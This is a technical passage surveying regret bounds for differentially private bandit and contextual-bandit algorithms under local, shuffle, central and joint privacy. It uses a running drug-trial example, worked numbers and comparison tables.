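The 1/ε² law holds for fixed cure rates. If the rates are the worst possible for a given T, regret is multiplied only by about 1/ε. Basu, Dimitrakakis and Tossou (2019), in *Privacy in Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a lower bound of order √(KT)/ε for small ε, and the algorithms of Ren and colleagues come within a factor of √(log T) of it. *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (2026) gives a lower bound for bandits with contexts that also has a factor of 1/ε. The factor is smaller than 1/ε² because, when the gap between arms is too small for the learner to find the best one, the learner loses only that small gap in each round. With 100 arms, a million rounds and ε = 0.1, √(KT) is 10,000.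 Ignoring constants, local privacy multiplies this by 10, while central privacy adds about 14,000.

These results concern average regret, and a single trial may be much worse than the average. *Lower bounds for Bayesian CVaR in interactive problems with local differential privacy* (Bongole, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the average loss in the worst share of runs, such as the worst 5%. The proof also limits the information in each report and adds up these limits over the rounds. The bound depends on the logarithm of the share, so it rises slowly as the share gets smaller.

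### Bernoulli noise, Laplace noise and Thompson sampling

The patient's device could instead add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the reward and send the result. Ren and colleagues analysed UCB rules for both mechanisms. Their bound for the Laplace version is (1 + 4/ε)² times the bound for ordinary UCB, and this factor is always larger than the Bernoulli factor.

Experiments compared the Bernoulli and Laplace versions with ordinary UCB on 20 arms with mean rewards from 0.5 to 0.9, averaging over 50 runs. At ε = 2, the Bernoulli version had 1.6 times the regret of ordinary UCB, and the Laplace version had 8.5 times. The theoretical limits were 1.7 and 9.0, respectively.

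Much of that difference comes from the analysis rather than the noise. Laplace noise of scale 1/ε has variance 2/ε², and a patient's outcome has variance of about 1/4 when the success rate is near 50%. A learner that averages the reports and uses margins of the right width therefore needs about 1 + 8/ε² times as many patients as it would without privacy.

| ε | Bernoulli | Laplace, from the variance | Laplace, proven bound |
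|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 9 | 25 |
| 0.2 | 101 | 201 | 441 |
| 0.1 | 401 | 801 | 1,681 |

Laplace noise is thus about half as efficient as randomised response when ε is small. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds on sums of Laplace noise might improve their result for that mechanism.

Neither the Laplace nor the Bernoulli mechanism works directly on rewards with no upper or lower limit, such as a change in blood pressure. Ren and colleagues therefore first pass the reward through 1/(1+e^(−r)), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The gaps between arms shrink by a constant factor but keep their order if all arms have the same noise. In a test with Gaussian rewards and ε = 0.5, regret was 15 times as high as ordinary UCB's under the Laplace mechanism and 10 times as high under the Bernoulli mechanism.

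Thompson sampling runs on randomised reports almost unchanged. In the version by Gajane and colleagues, the doctor draws a plausible report rate for each drug, converts the draws into cure rates and gives the drug with the highest result. The conversion matters only if reports are randomised differently for different drugs, for example because one treats a more sensitive condition. Two drugs with the same report rate can then have different cure rates. This algorithm also matches their lower bound in the limit.

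Jiang, Zhao and Li (2021), in *Thompson Sampling under Bernoulli Rewards with Local Differential Privacy*, repeated the 20-arm experiment and found that Thompson sampling had lower regret than UCB at the same ε. They also tried sending a 1 with a probability that rises non-linearly with the reward, such as e^(εr)/(e^ε + 1), and argued that this can separate arms with similar means faster.

The exponential formula can also put arms in the wrong order. Suppose drug A gives every patient a reward of 0.55, while drug B gives half of them 1 and the other half 0. A has the higher mean reward, 0.55 to 0.50. But with ε = 1, 46.6% of A's reports are 1s, compared with 50% of B's, so the learner settles on B. The linear formula avoids this because its mean report depends only on the mean reward. When outcomes are only 0 or 1, all the formulas are identical.

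### Hiding each report in a crowd

Local protection requires a lot of noise because the doctor can see who sent each report, so each report has to protect its sender on its own. In the shuffle model, patients randomise their outcomes only lightly and send them to an intermediary, the shuffler, which removes the names, puts the whole batch of reports in random order and passes them to the doctor. The privacy guarantee applies to the shuffled batch.

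*Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple protocol for n patients with outcomes of 0 or 1. Each patient sends the true outcome with probability 1 − p and a fair coin toss with probability p, where p is about ln(1/δ)/(ε²n). With 1,000 patients, ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, p is about 1.4%, ignoring constants. About 14 patients would then send a coin toss, whereas about 270 would send a false report in the local model at the same ε.

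Fourteen coin tosses are enough because a shuffled list of 0s and 1s contains no information beyond the number of 1s. To learn Alice's outcome, an observer who knows everyone else's would have to detect a difference of one in that number, and the coin tosses add noise with a standard deviation of about √14/2 = 1.9. The noise stays the same however many patients take part, since p falls as n rises. In general, the error is of order √(log(1/δ))/ε, compared with √n/ε in the local model.

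Tenenbaum and colleagues built the first bandit algorithms based on this idea. The server assigns one arm to a batch of new users. Each user sends the true reward bit along with some random bits, the shuffler mixes the bits from the whole batch, and the server subtracts the expected number of random 1s from the total. Batches can be small because users can send more random bits when there are fewer people to hide among. The server then eliminates weak arms in phases, as DP-SE does.

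Each batch gets the same amount of noise whatever its size, so many small batches accumulate a lot of noise, but a large batch commits many users to an arm that may be terrible. With batches of a fixed size, privacy adds regret of order K·log(1/δ)/ε². With batches that double in size, it adds K·√(log(1/δ))·(log T)/ε. For ε = 0.1, δ = one in a million and 10,000 rounds, these come to about 1,380 and 340 per arm, ignoring constants. At ε = 1 they are 14 and 34, so doubling adds less regret only when privacy protection is strong.

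Tenenbaum and colleagues compared their result with a central-model bound of order K/ε for the added regret. Sajed and Sheffet dispute that bound. The shuffle algorithm's added regret exceeds the central model's undisputed K·(log T)/ε by a factor of only √(log(1/δ)).

### Adding up without seeing the parts

Secure aggregation removes that last factor. It is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server the sum of a batch of numbers and nothing else. Chowdhury and Zhou (2022), in *Distributed Differential Privacy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, combine it with successive elimination in doubling batches and achieve pure differential privacy with regret of order

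Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)/ε,

the same as in the central model.

Each patient contributes a small part of the noise, and the parts sum to a single draw of Laplace noise. The protocol works only with whole numbers, so the steps for a batch of n patients are as follows.

1. Each device multiplies the reward by a precision g of about ε√n and rounds it up or down at random, so that it stays correct on average.
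2. The device adds the difference between two draws from a Pólya distribution. The distribution is chosen so that n such differences sum exactly to Laplace noise on the whole numbers.
3. It sends the remainder after division by a large number m, and the protocol adds up all the remainders in the same way.
4. The server corrects for the wrap-around and divides by g.

For 1,024 patients, ε = 1 and T = 10,000, g is 32 and each patient sends 16 bits. The formula for the Pólya distribution implies that only about seven of the 1,024 patients add any noise, and the others send their exact rewards. This is safe as long as nobody can see an individual message.

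In simulations on 20 random sets of arms, the algorithm's average regret per round was slightly higher in short runs than that of DP-SE, the central-model algorithm, but approached it as the number of rounds grew. A second version replaces the Pólya noise with Skellam noise, the difference of two Poisson draws. This version gives a Rényi guarantee, which is weaker than pure privacy but stronger than approximate privacy, and reduces the added regret to about K·√(log T)/ε.

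The next table compares the trust models on one batch of 1,024 patients who take a drug with a 60% cure rate. It gives the standard deviation of the noise that privacy adds to the number of cures. Chance alone gives that number a standard deviation of about 16. The shuffle figures use δ = one in a million, and both they and the regret bounds omit constant factors.

| Model | What the collector receives | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 | Regret |
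|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | every true outcome | 1.4 | 14 | Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)/ε |
| Secure aggregation | one noisy total | 1.4 | 14 | Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)/ε |
| Shuffle | reports without names | 1.9 | 19 | Σ (log T)/Δₐ + K·(log T)·√(log(1/δ))/ε |
| Local | a noisy report from each patient | 31 | 320 | (1/ε²)·Σ (log T)/Δₐ |

A trusted doctor could run the shuffle protocol without an intermediary, so adding one can't improve on the best a trusted doctor can do. Lower bounds for the central model therefore also apply to the shuffle model. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* (2026) uses this argument for bandits with contexts.

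The same ranking appears when the arms have features in common. *Distributed Linear Bandits with Differential Privacy* (Li, Zhou and Ji, 2022) studies decisions that affect everyone at once, such as the settings of a mobile phone mast, where only a sample of users report back. The paper uses one algorithm under all three models. Without privacy, the algorithm's regret grows as T^(1−α/2), where a larger α means a larger sample. Central and shuffle privacy each add a term that grows as T^(1−α), which becomes negligible in long runs. Local privacy adds a term of order T^(1−α/2)/ε, which grows as fast as the regret from learning, although the paper describes the regret added by privacy in general as a lower-order term.

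### Objections to the intermediary

Patients who distrust the doctor have to trust the shuffler instead. Tenenbaum and colleagues assume that the shuffler is perfectly secure and removes identifying details such as timestamps. If it fails, little protection remains, because a patient who sends the truth 98.6% of the time and a coin toss otherwise has a local guarantee of only about ε = 5. More generally, Cheu and colleagues prove that any shuffle protocol with one message per user gives each report a local guarantee of at most ε + ln n, which is 7.9 for 1,000 patients and ε = 1. A failure of secure aggregation would expose patients more, because nearly everyone sends an exact reward.

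Cheu and colleagues answer that the trust can be divided among the servers of a mixnet, a chain of servers run, for instance, by different organisations. Users encrypt their messages once for each server, and every server removes one layer and reorders the batch. The final order is random as long as one server is honest. This is a weaker requirement than trusting a particular organisation, but it still requires more trust than the local model.

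Colluding users also weaken the protocol. If they share their coin tosses with the doctor, the doctor can subtract those tosses, which leaves less noise to hide everyone else. The protocol can allow for this by basing p on a cautious estimate of the number of honest users. If only half are honest, p has to double, and the noise in the total grows by about 40%. Local privacy avoids this problem because each patient's protection depends only on that patient's own randomisation, but it gives dishonest reports more weight. The doctor divides by s to correct for the randomisation, so at ε = 0.1 one invented report shifts the estimated number of cures by 20.

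The shuffler also has to wait until it has enough messages, so the learner can't update after each patient. This adds little regret, since the best central algorithms work in batches anyway. A more important limit is that the analysis by Tenenbaum and colleagues applies only if each person takes part once. Someone who returns in several batches has a weaker guarantee. Chowdhury and Zhou developed their Rényi version partly for this case, because its privacy losses add up more slowly than those of approximate privacy.

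## When personal characteristics guide the choice

So far the doctor has looked for one drug that is best for everyone. Now suppose that half of all patients carry a gene variant. Drug A cures 80% of carriers and 60% of other patients, while drug B cures 60% of carriers and 80% of other patients. Each drug cures 70% of patients overall, so a doctor who ignores the variant cures 70% whichever drug she chooses. A doctor who tests for the variant can give drug A to carriers and drug B to everyone else, which cures 80%, or 1,000 more patients out of every 10,000.

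In a contextual bandit, the learner sees the patient's characteristics, called the context, before choosing an arm. Regret now compares each choice with the best arm for that patient. For an online shop, the context is search words and past purchases. The context can be as sensitive as the outcome, so a patient's record now contains both.

### The prescription reveals the patient's type

Even if the doctor already knows all the cure rates above, the doctor must give some patients the wrong drug for the list of prescriptions to satisfy ordinary differential privacy. The following steps show this for any one patient, say Alice.

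1. Hold every other patient's record fixed. Let x be the chance that Alice gets the wrong drug (B) if she is a carrier, and y the chance that she gets the wrong drug (A) if she is not.
2. Alice's type is part of one record, so privacy limits how much it can affect the chance that she gets A. That chance is 1 − x if she is a carrier and y if she is not, so 1 − x ≤ e^ε·y + δ.
3. The same argument for drug B gives 1 − y ≤ e^ε·x + δ.
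4. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives (x + y)/2 ≥ (1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε).

Half of all patients are carriers, so the left-hand side is the chance that a patient gets the wrong drug. These are the minimum losses when δ is 0.

| ε | Patients on the wrong drug | Cures lost per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 950 |
| 1 | 26.9% | 538 |
| 3 | 4.7% | 95 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 13 |

A doctor who applied randomised response to each gene test and then prescribed accordingly would match these figures exactly. A longer trial doesn't help, because the doctor has nothing left to learn. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) proves a version with a looser constant. For ε below ln 2 and δ below 1/4, regret is at least T/4 in a problem where each wrong choice adds 2 to the regret.

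The argument assumes that the context is secret. If the trial publishes everyone's gene test results and hides only the outcomes, changing Alice's secret data no longer changes which drug suits her, and ordinary privacy is compatible with learning.

Yang, Mushsharat and colleagues (2026), in *Online Allocation with Differential Privacy*, found the same conflict in problems where users share a limited resource. In one of their examples, a battery-powered server decides, request by request, whether to process a task itself or pass it to another machine. They prove that under ordinary differential privacy, regret must grow in proportion to T. They also prove that in the long run, a private algorithm can guarantee a competitive ratio (its total reward divided by the best total possible with hindsight) of at most δ, and a safe δ is close to zero.

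Privacy can reduce accuracy much more here than in the two-drug result because there can be many more options. Suppose there are K kinds of request, and a different action pays off for each. Under privacy, the chance of picking the right action for a request is at most e^ε times the chance of picking that action for some other fixed request, plus δ. For the fixed request, the chances of picking each of the K actions add up to at most 1, so the average chance of success across the K kinds is at most e^ε/K + δ. With 1,000 kinds of request, ε = 1 and negligible δ, this limit is about 0.3%.

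### Joint differential privacy

Shariff and Sheffet avoid the problem by letting a patient's own prescription depend freely on the patient's own data. They took the idea, joint differential privacy, from research on games with many players. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Private Learning in Linear Contextual Bandits*, call their version "anticipating" joint differential privacy. It requires that for every round t, every two histories H and H′ that differ only in patient t's record, every sequence of later contexts and rewards, and every set E of later choices,

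Pr[(a_{t+1}, …, a_T) ∈ E | H] ≤ e^ε · Pr[(a_{t+1}, …, a_T) ∈ E | H′] + δ.

The later contexts and rewards can be anything, so the guarantee holds even if every later patient colludes with the attacker and lies about symptoms and results. Choices before round t need no condition, because the doctor made them before patient t arrived. The doctor who knows the cure rates and always prescribes the right drug satisfies this definition with ε = 0, since no patient's record affects anyone else's prescription.

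Now suppose Alice takes her prescription to a pharmacist who knows that the doctor gives drug A to carriers 95% of the time and to other patients 5% of the time. The pharmacist initially gives Alice a 50% chance of being a carrier, but is 95% sure after seeing that the prescription is for drug A. Under ordinary privacy at ε = 0.1, the pharmacist could be at most 52.5% sure, but joint privacy sets no limit on this inference, however small ε is.

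Joint privacy therefore doesn't protect Alice's type from anyone who sees her own prescription, such as her insurer or a relative who opens the medicine cabinet. A trial report that lists every patient's drug, like the dose-finding report described earlier, would expose every patient's type in the same way. Alice's outcome is safer because the doctor chose her drug before the outcome existed, and later prescriptions barely depend on it. The pharmacist therefore learns little about her recovery beyond the general cure rate for people like her.

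Joint privacy suits resource allocation because users usually see only their own allocations, but it doesn't remove the conflict entirely. A user whose request the server turns away can infer that earlier users drained the battery, and what one user should get depends on what the others need. Yang and colleagues prove that a jointly private algorithm's competitive ratio on the worst sequence is at most 1 − (1 − δ)/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 52.5% at ε = 0.1 when δ is negligible. Over long sequences, their algorithms can still come close to the best achievable ratio.

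### A private version of LinUCB

A doctor who records age, weight, medical history and genes can't learn a separate cure rate for every combination. A common solution is to describe each patient-drug pair by a list x of d numbers and assume that the mean reward is θ·x, where θ is an unknown list that is the same for everyone.

LinUCB, a version of UCB for this problem, estimates θ by regression. Like the regression learner described earlier, it needs only two running totals, G = Σ x·xᵀ and u = Σ y·x, where y is a patient's reward. The matrix G measures how much data the doctor has in each direction.

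With V equal to G plus a small constant on the diagonal, the estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹u and the score of a drug is

θ̂·x + β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

The second term is the UCB margin, and β sets its width.

Shariff and Sheffet add noise to both totals. They append the reward y to the list x and keep one running total of the resulting (d+1) × (d+1) matrices. This total contains both G and u, and they release it through a binary tree with Gaussian noise in every entry. The doctor then combines the noisy totals with the current patient's context. The totals satisfy ordinary privacy, but the prescription satisfies only joint privacy because it uses that context directly.

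The noise can make the matrix imply a negative amount of data in some direction, which leaves the square root in the score undefined. Shariff and Sheffet prevent this by adding 2Υ to every diagonal entry, where Υ is a size that the noise almost never exceeds. They also tried Wishart noise, which is built from random vectors the way G is built from patients, so it never adds a negative amount in any direction.

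If θ has length at most 1, the width becomes

β = σ·√(2·ln(2/α) + ln det V − d·ln ρ_min) + √ρ_max + γ,

where σ measures the randomness of the rewards, α is the accepted chance of error, and ρ_min and ρ_max are the smallest and largest amounts that the noise and the added diagonal contribute to V in any direction. The first term covers chance. The term √ρ_max covers the bias from the larger diagonal, which pulls the estimate towards zero, and γ covers the noise in u. With Gaussian noise, √ρ_max and γ both grow in proportion to 1/√ε.

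The constants in the formulas are large. For d = 5, a million patients, ε = 1, α and δ of one in a million, and rewards between −1 and 1, Υ is about 237,000 and β is about 900, compared with a β of about 10 without privacy. Even if a single drug and patient type made up all the data, the margin after a million patients would be at least 0.7, which is too wide to separate most drugs.

Ignoring logarithms, the regret is of order

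d·√T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε).

If the best option always leads by a fixed gap, regret grows only as a power of log T. In simulations with d = 5, 25 options per round and ε = 1, the regret of ordinary LinUCB was too small to see on the plot, while the private versions kept accumulating regret for most of the first 20 million rounds. Gaussian noise did better than Wishart noise. The simulations used δ = 0.1, and a δ small enough to be safe would have required more noise.

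Privacy adds a term of order K·(log T)/ε to the regret of an ordinary bandit, but in this bound it adds a term that grows as fast as the regret from learning. Azize and Basu asked whether a term that large was necessary.

### When the doctor never sees the characteristics

In the local model, the doctor sends a prescribing rule to the patient's device. The device applies the rule to the true context and sends back only a randomised version of the context, drug and reward. In 2020, Kai Zheng and colleagues achieved regret of order T^(3/4) in this model and suggested that √T might be impossible. A 2021 method achieved √T regret, but only when patients varied enough in every direction.

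Li, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2024), in *On the Optimal Regret of Locally Private Linear Contextual Bandit*, achieved √T regret without that condition when contexts are drawn at random and the number of options is limited. They first worked out why earlier proofs had stopped at T^(3/4).

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients have a rare type. At ε = 1, the local noise in a total over all the patients is of order 100, about as large as the number of rare patients, so the doctor can't find out which drug suits them. At worst, all 100 get the wrong drug, so the regret is at most 100, which is √T. But the usual proofs give a bound of 1,000, which is T^(3/4). They take the average squared error of the predictions, which can be as high as 1 in 100 here, and multiply its square root, 1 in 10, by the number of patients. Li and colleagues prove that no locally private estimate can avoid this problem under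 squared error, so they use the average absolute error instead.

They also found that the obvious mechanism, which adds Laplace noise to each patient's features and reward, can't do better than T^(2/3). The difficulty is a feature that matters but is always small, such as one that is always 0.05 or −0.05, because noise with a scale of 1 swamps it. If the doctor knew in advance that the feature was small, the device could multiply it by 20 before adding the noise.

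Their algorithm learns which features are small as it runs. It privately estimates the main direction in which patients differ, sorts patients into bins by how far they lie along that direction, and repeats this inside each bin for d layers, where d is the number of features. It scales the noise in each bin to the size of the features there. The regret is of order (log T)^d·√T/ε, which grows exponentially with d. For d = 5, ignoring constants, this is lower than T^(3/4) only beyond about 10^39 rounds. The result settled a question about growth rates, but the algorithm isn't practical with more than a few features.

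### Giving rare patients more weight

In 2025, Fan Chen and Alexander Rakhlin published a method that reduced the local regret to order √(d³T)/ε but needs exponential computing time. Chen and colleagues then found an efficient method, which they call private re-weighted regression.

The method first learns a matrix U from part of the data, under privacy protection. It then divides each patient's influence on the regression by the length of Ux, where x is the vector of the patient's characteristics. If each patient has exactly one of d types, and a share p of patients have a given type, U stretches that type's direction by about 1/p. After the division, every patient contributes a vector of length 1, so the same amount of noise protects everyone. Converting back to the original scale makes the error for that type proportional to 1/p, but only a share p of patients have it, so rare and common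 types add about the same amount to the average absolute error.

The method also covers generalised linear models, which pass θ·x through a fixed curve, such as a logistic curve that keeps every predicted cure rate between 0 and 1. For these models, Chen and colleagues obtain regret of order d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε under joint privacy and √(d⁵T)/ε under local privacy. For linear models with only a few options, regret under joint privacy is of order √(dT) + d^(3/2)/ε.

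Under joint privacy, ε now appears only in a term that doesn't grow with T, apart from logarithms. With d = 5, a million patients and ε = 0.1, the bound for few options is 2,236 for learning plus 112 for privacy, ignoring constants and logarithms. The private LinUCB bound is 5,000 for learning plus 10,600 for privacy. The result answers Azize and Basu's question only in part, because Chen and colleagues assume that contexts come at random from a fixed distribution, while private LinUCB works for any sequence of contexts.

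### Shuffling, and models without a formula

Regret under the shuffle model falls between the joint and local results. In *Privacy Amplification via Shuffling for Linear Contextual Bandits*, Garcelon, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2021) obtained regret of T^(2/3)/ε^(1/3) and argued that the learner has to decide from the data when to update. In *Shuffle Private Linear Contextual Bandits*, Chowdhury and Zhou (2022) reached T^(3/5) with a fixed update schedule and wrote that the earlier proof probably has a gap in its treatment of data-dependent updates. In their analysis of returning patients, regret rises to T^(2/3), the same as with a trusted doctor.

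Generalised linear models are harder because no formula gives the estimate from a few running totals. The learner has to run an optimisation procedure, and that procedure has to be private too. *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy for Generalized Linear Contextual Bandits* solves this in two settings. For random contexts and the shuffle model, its regret is of order

d^(3/2)·√(T·log T)/√ε,

which is √(d/ε) times the rate without privacy. For arbitrary contexts and joint privacy, it is of order

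d·√T·log T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε)·(log T)·(d + log T)^(1/4).

Both terms grow as √T, so a longer trial doesn't make the second one negligible, although the paper describes it as only an additive correction. With d = 5 and a million patients, and ignoring constants, the second term is 1.4 times the first at ε = 1 and 4.4 times the first at ε = 0.1.

The algorithm for arbitrary contexts must also limit what the timing of its updates reveals about patients, because it updates its rule only after a patient with unusual enough features arrives. The paper proves that the timing of updates other than those a patient triggers herself reveals little about her.

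The next table compares the results so far, ignoring constants and logarithms except for the factor (log T)^d.

| Privacy | Contexts | Regret | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | any | d√T + d^(3/4)·√(T/ε) | Shariff and Sheffet |
| Joint | random | d²√T + d^(5/2)/ε | Chen and colleagues |
| Shuffle | any | T^(3/5) | Chowdhury and Zhou |
| Shuffle | random | d^(3/2)·√(T/ε) | *Shuffle and Joint Differential Privacy* |
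| Local | random | (log T)^d·√T/ε | Li and colleagues |
| Local | random | √(d⁵T)/ε | Chen and colleagues |

For linear models under local privacy, no method can achieve regret lower than d√T/ε, and the best known efficient method has regret d^(3/2) times that bound.

### Private policy optimisation

Many practical systems use nonlinear prediction models. Attias, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private*, study one of the simplest ways to learn with such models. The learner starts by choosing all K arms equally often. It then fits a model that predicts the loss of each arm for each context, and multiplies the probability of every arm by e^(−η × predicted loss), where η is a small step size. Earlier proofs for such methods needed a bonus for arms the learner had rarely tried. Attias and colleagues show that the bonus is unnecessary,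 because small steps keep every arm in use long enough to correct a bad early prediction.

Their private version works in doubling batches and, like DP-SE, discards old data. It fits each new model privately to the latest batch alone, so the privacy loss doesn't add up. If the true loss function is one of a finite list F of candidates, regret is of order

√(KT·log|F|)·(1 + 1/√ε)

under pure privacy, ignoring other logarithms. The word "optimal" in the title is accurate for learning without privacy. With privacy, the bound is twice as high at ε = 1 and about four times as high at ε = 0.1.

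The privacy guarantee covers the published models and the rules that turn a context into a prescription. Each patient's app can apply the published rule to the patient's own data, which gives joint privacy.

Attias and colleagues tested private versions of several algorithms on 100 classification datasets with 1,000 to 100,000 rounds, at δ = 10⁻⁵. At ε = 1, a version of policy optimisation that kept the exploration bonus generally did best, followed by plain policy optimisation and two other methods. LinUCB was in the weakest group. They suggest that gradual updates react less to noise in the fitted models. But they tuned each algorithm separately for every dataset and privacy level by comparing final losses, which a real trial couldn't do without using more of its patients' data.

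### Many types of patient, and treatment over several visits

If patients fall into S separate types with nothing in common, the doctor has to learn the best drug for each type separately. Without privacy, the regret is of order √(SKT). *Improved regret bounds in tabular RL under local differential privacy* (November 2026) proves that under local privacy with ε up to 1 it is at least of order

S·√(KT)/ε.

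In the paper's notation, this is S√(AK)/ε, with A arms and K users. The paper also gives an algorithm that matches this bound up to a factor of √(log K).

Local privacy for S·K separate arms would add only √(SKT)/ε to the regret, so hiding the type adds a factor of √S. To see why, suppose that all types are equally common and the doctor sends each patient a table with one drug for each type. About T/K patients receive a table that assigns drug A to type 1, but only 1 in S of them has type 1. The doctor doesn't know which ones, so the noise from all T/K reports, about √(T/K)/ε, enters the estimate. Dividing this noise by the T/(SK) relevant patients gives an error of S·√(K/T)/ε per patient, which adds up to the bound of S·√(KT)/ε over T patients.

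In the matching algorithm, each patient sends S bits, one for each type. The bit for the patient's own type is 1 with probability one half after a cure, and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(e^ε + 1). With 100 types and ε = 1, each patient sends about 27 false 1s on average. The extra factor disappears once ε reaches about ln S, which is 4.6 for 100 types, but an ε that large gives weak protection.

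In reinforcement learning, a patient makes H visits, and each drug affects both the reward and the patient's state at the next visit. A contextual bandit is the special case with one visit, so ordinary differential privacy forces regret proportional to T in reinforcement learning too. Local privacy now covers a patient's whole course of treatment, and under it the paper proves a lower bound on regret of order H·S·√(KT)/ε for S states. In its hardest example, the drug at the first visit decides whether the patient moves to a permanently good or a permanently bad state, so one wrong choice lowers the reward at every later visit.

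The best upper bound for small ε is H²·S²·√(KT)/ε. It comes from having each patient report on a single visit chosen at random, which needs much less noise than reporting on all of them. The two bounds differ by a factor of H·S, or 1,000 for ten visits and 100 states. The paper suggests that the lower bound may be the right one. It conjectures that removing the extra factor of S will require methods that learn each drug's value directly, without first estimating how patients move between states. Existing analyses of such methods don't reach the best rates even without privacy.

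## Estimating treatment effects and stopping early

Besides keeping regret low, the doctor running a trial usually wants to report how much better one drug is, to name the better drug with a known chance of error, and to stop once the evidence is strong enough. These aims conflict with low regret, because giving few patients the worse drug leaves little data on it.

### Regret against precision

Suppose again that A cures 80% of patients, B cures 60%, and 10,000 patients take part. The table shows how the number of patients on B affects the regret and the standard error of the estimated difference.

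| Patients on B | Cures lost | Standard error (points) | Regret × squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 18 | 5.2 | 0.05 |
| 500 | 100 | 2.2 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 400 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | 0.08 |

The top row is the leading term of the lowest possible regret, and the bottom row is a conventional trial. The last column barely moves because regret is 0.2 times the number of patients on B, while the squared error is roughly 0.24 divided by that number. Multiplying them cancels the number of patients. (In the bottom row, uncertainty about A adds a little.)

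Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem in *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design*. They assume that patients fall into M types with nothing in common, and that the doctor wants the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the difference between the drugs' mean outcomes for each type. Let e be the largest mean squared error over the M types. For every combination of allocation rule and estimator, there are some cure rates for which

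e × Regret ≥ a constant × M.

The factor M appears because regret adds up over the types while e records only the worst one.

Their algorithm, ConSE, reaches this bound up to a constant at any point the doctor chooses between low regret and high precision:

1. In the first half of the trial, it runs successive elimination separately for each type, choosing drugs by coin toss until it eliminates one.
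2. It counts how often each type appears, and sets m to the rarest type's count raised to the power 1 − α, or to ln T if that is larger.
3. At the start of the second half, the next m patients of each type get a drug by coin toss. The published estimate is the difference between the two averages among these patients only.
4. Everyone else gets the drug that won in the first half.

The doctor sets α between 0, which gives the most precise estimates, and 1, which gives the least regret. The next table shows the results of the algorithm's formulas for 100,000 patients of four equally common types, where one drug cures 80% of each type and the other cures 60%.

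| α | Coin-toss patients per type (m) | Cures lost in step 3 | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,500 | 5,000 | 0.8 |
| 0.25 | 1,182 | 473 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 112 | 45 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 26 |

The experiment loses about 730 cures finding the winners in the first half, whatever α is, so setting α much above 0.25 greatly reduces precision and saves very few cures. The theorem doesn't show this because it leaves out constants.

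Step 3 collects new data because the first-half averages depend on when the algorithm stopped tossing coins. With m fixed beforehand, the new estimate is unbiased and approximately normal, so the doctor can compute an ordinary confidence interval. The estimate's variance is 2(σ_A² + σ_B²)/m, where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the outcomes on each drug. The paper gives half this value, which would require m patients on each drug instead of m in total.

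### Noisy averages and random batch lengths

DP-ConSE, the private version, adds Laplace noise to each batch average, as DP-SE does. It also has to hide patients' types, which leak through the timing of its decisions. Suppose the doctor stops tossing coins for carriers of a gene variant after 1,830 carriers. An observer who knows everyone's type except Alice's can count the other carriers. If the switch comes after only 1,829 of them, Alice must be a carrier. DP-ConSE therefore adds a random whole number k to each batch length, with probability proportional to e^(−ε|k|/2). This changes the length by about 2 patients on average at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1, which is small compared with a batch of 1,830.

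These measures protect the assignments under joint privacy, which does not cover the patient's own prescription. The published effect estimate needs its own protection because anyone can read it. DP-ConSE adds Laplace noise of scale 2/(εm) to each type's estimate. Outcomes from the first half affect only the choice of winner, and outcomes from step 3 affect only the estimate, so no outcome incurs privacy loss from both releases.

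The table gives the standard deviation of this noise in percentage points, for the same four-type trial.

| Coin-toss patients per type | Chance alone | Noise, ε = 1 | Noise, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 1,182 | 2.6 | 0.24 | 2.4 |
| 12,500 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.23 |

The noise is smaller than chance variation once m is above about 10/ε².

### How free is "almost free"?

Li and colleagues conclude that privacy is "almost free" because DP-ConSE satisfies the same relation between error and regret as ConSE. The one drawback they name is that privacy raises the lowest regret a doctor can choose from order M·log T to order M·(log T)/ε.

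The conclusion depends on ε being a fixed constant, on large effects, and on a trial long enough for every type of patient. It also assumes that each type is about as common in the second half of the trial as in the first. The mix of patients can therefore vary with weekends and seasons, but no type can appear only late.

In the four-type trial, privacy makes almost no difference at ε = 1. The first batch of 1,830 patients per type usually identifies the better treatment, as it does without privacy. At ε = 0.1, the margin that allows for noise is 25 percentage points after the first batch, more than the true difference of 20, so DP-ConSE needs a second and much longer batch. It then assigns about 10,200 patients of each type by coin toss, and about 4,100 cures are lost in this first half, compared with 730 when one batch is enough.

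In a shorter trial with 10,000 patients in total, ConSE never picks a winner, even without privacy, because each type has about 1,250 patients in the first half and the first batch needs 1,535. If the drugs' cure rates differ by 2 percentage points instead of 20, each type needs about 180,000 patients.

DP-ConSE is (ε, 1/T)-private, which is a weak guarantee in one respect because an algorithm that publishes one random person's record has the same δ of 1/T. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's threshold for δ is ε²/T, which is 100 times smaller at ε = 0.1.

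### Characteristics measured on a scale

Age and blood pressure don't sort patients into a few types. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi (2025), in *Beyond ATE*, revise the framework for patients described by d numbers, assuming only that similar patients have similar cure rates. If E is the mean squared error of the estimated effect, averaged over patients, then up to logarithms

Regret ≥ max{ H · E^(−(2+d)/2), R_min }, with H = (mean of |Δ(X)|^(2/(4+d)))^((4+d)/2).

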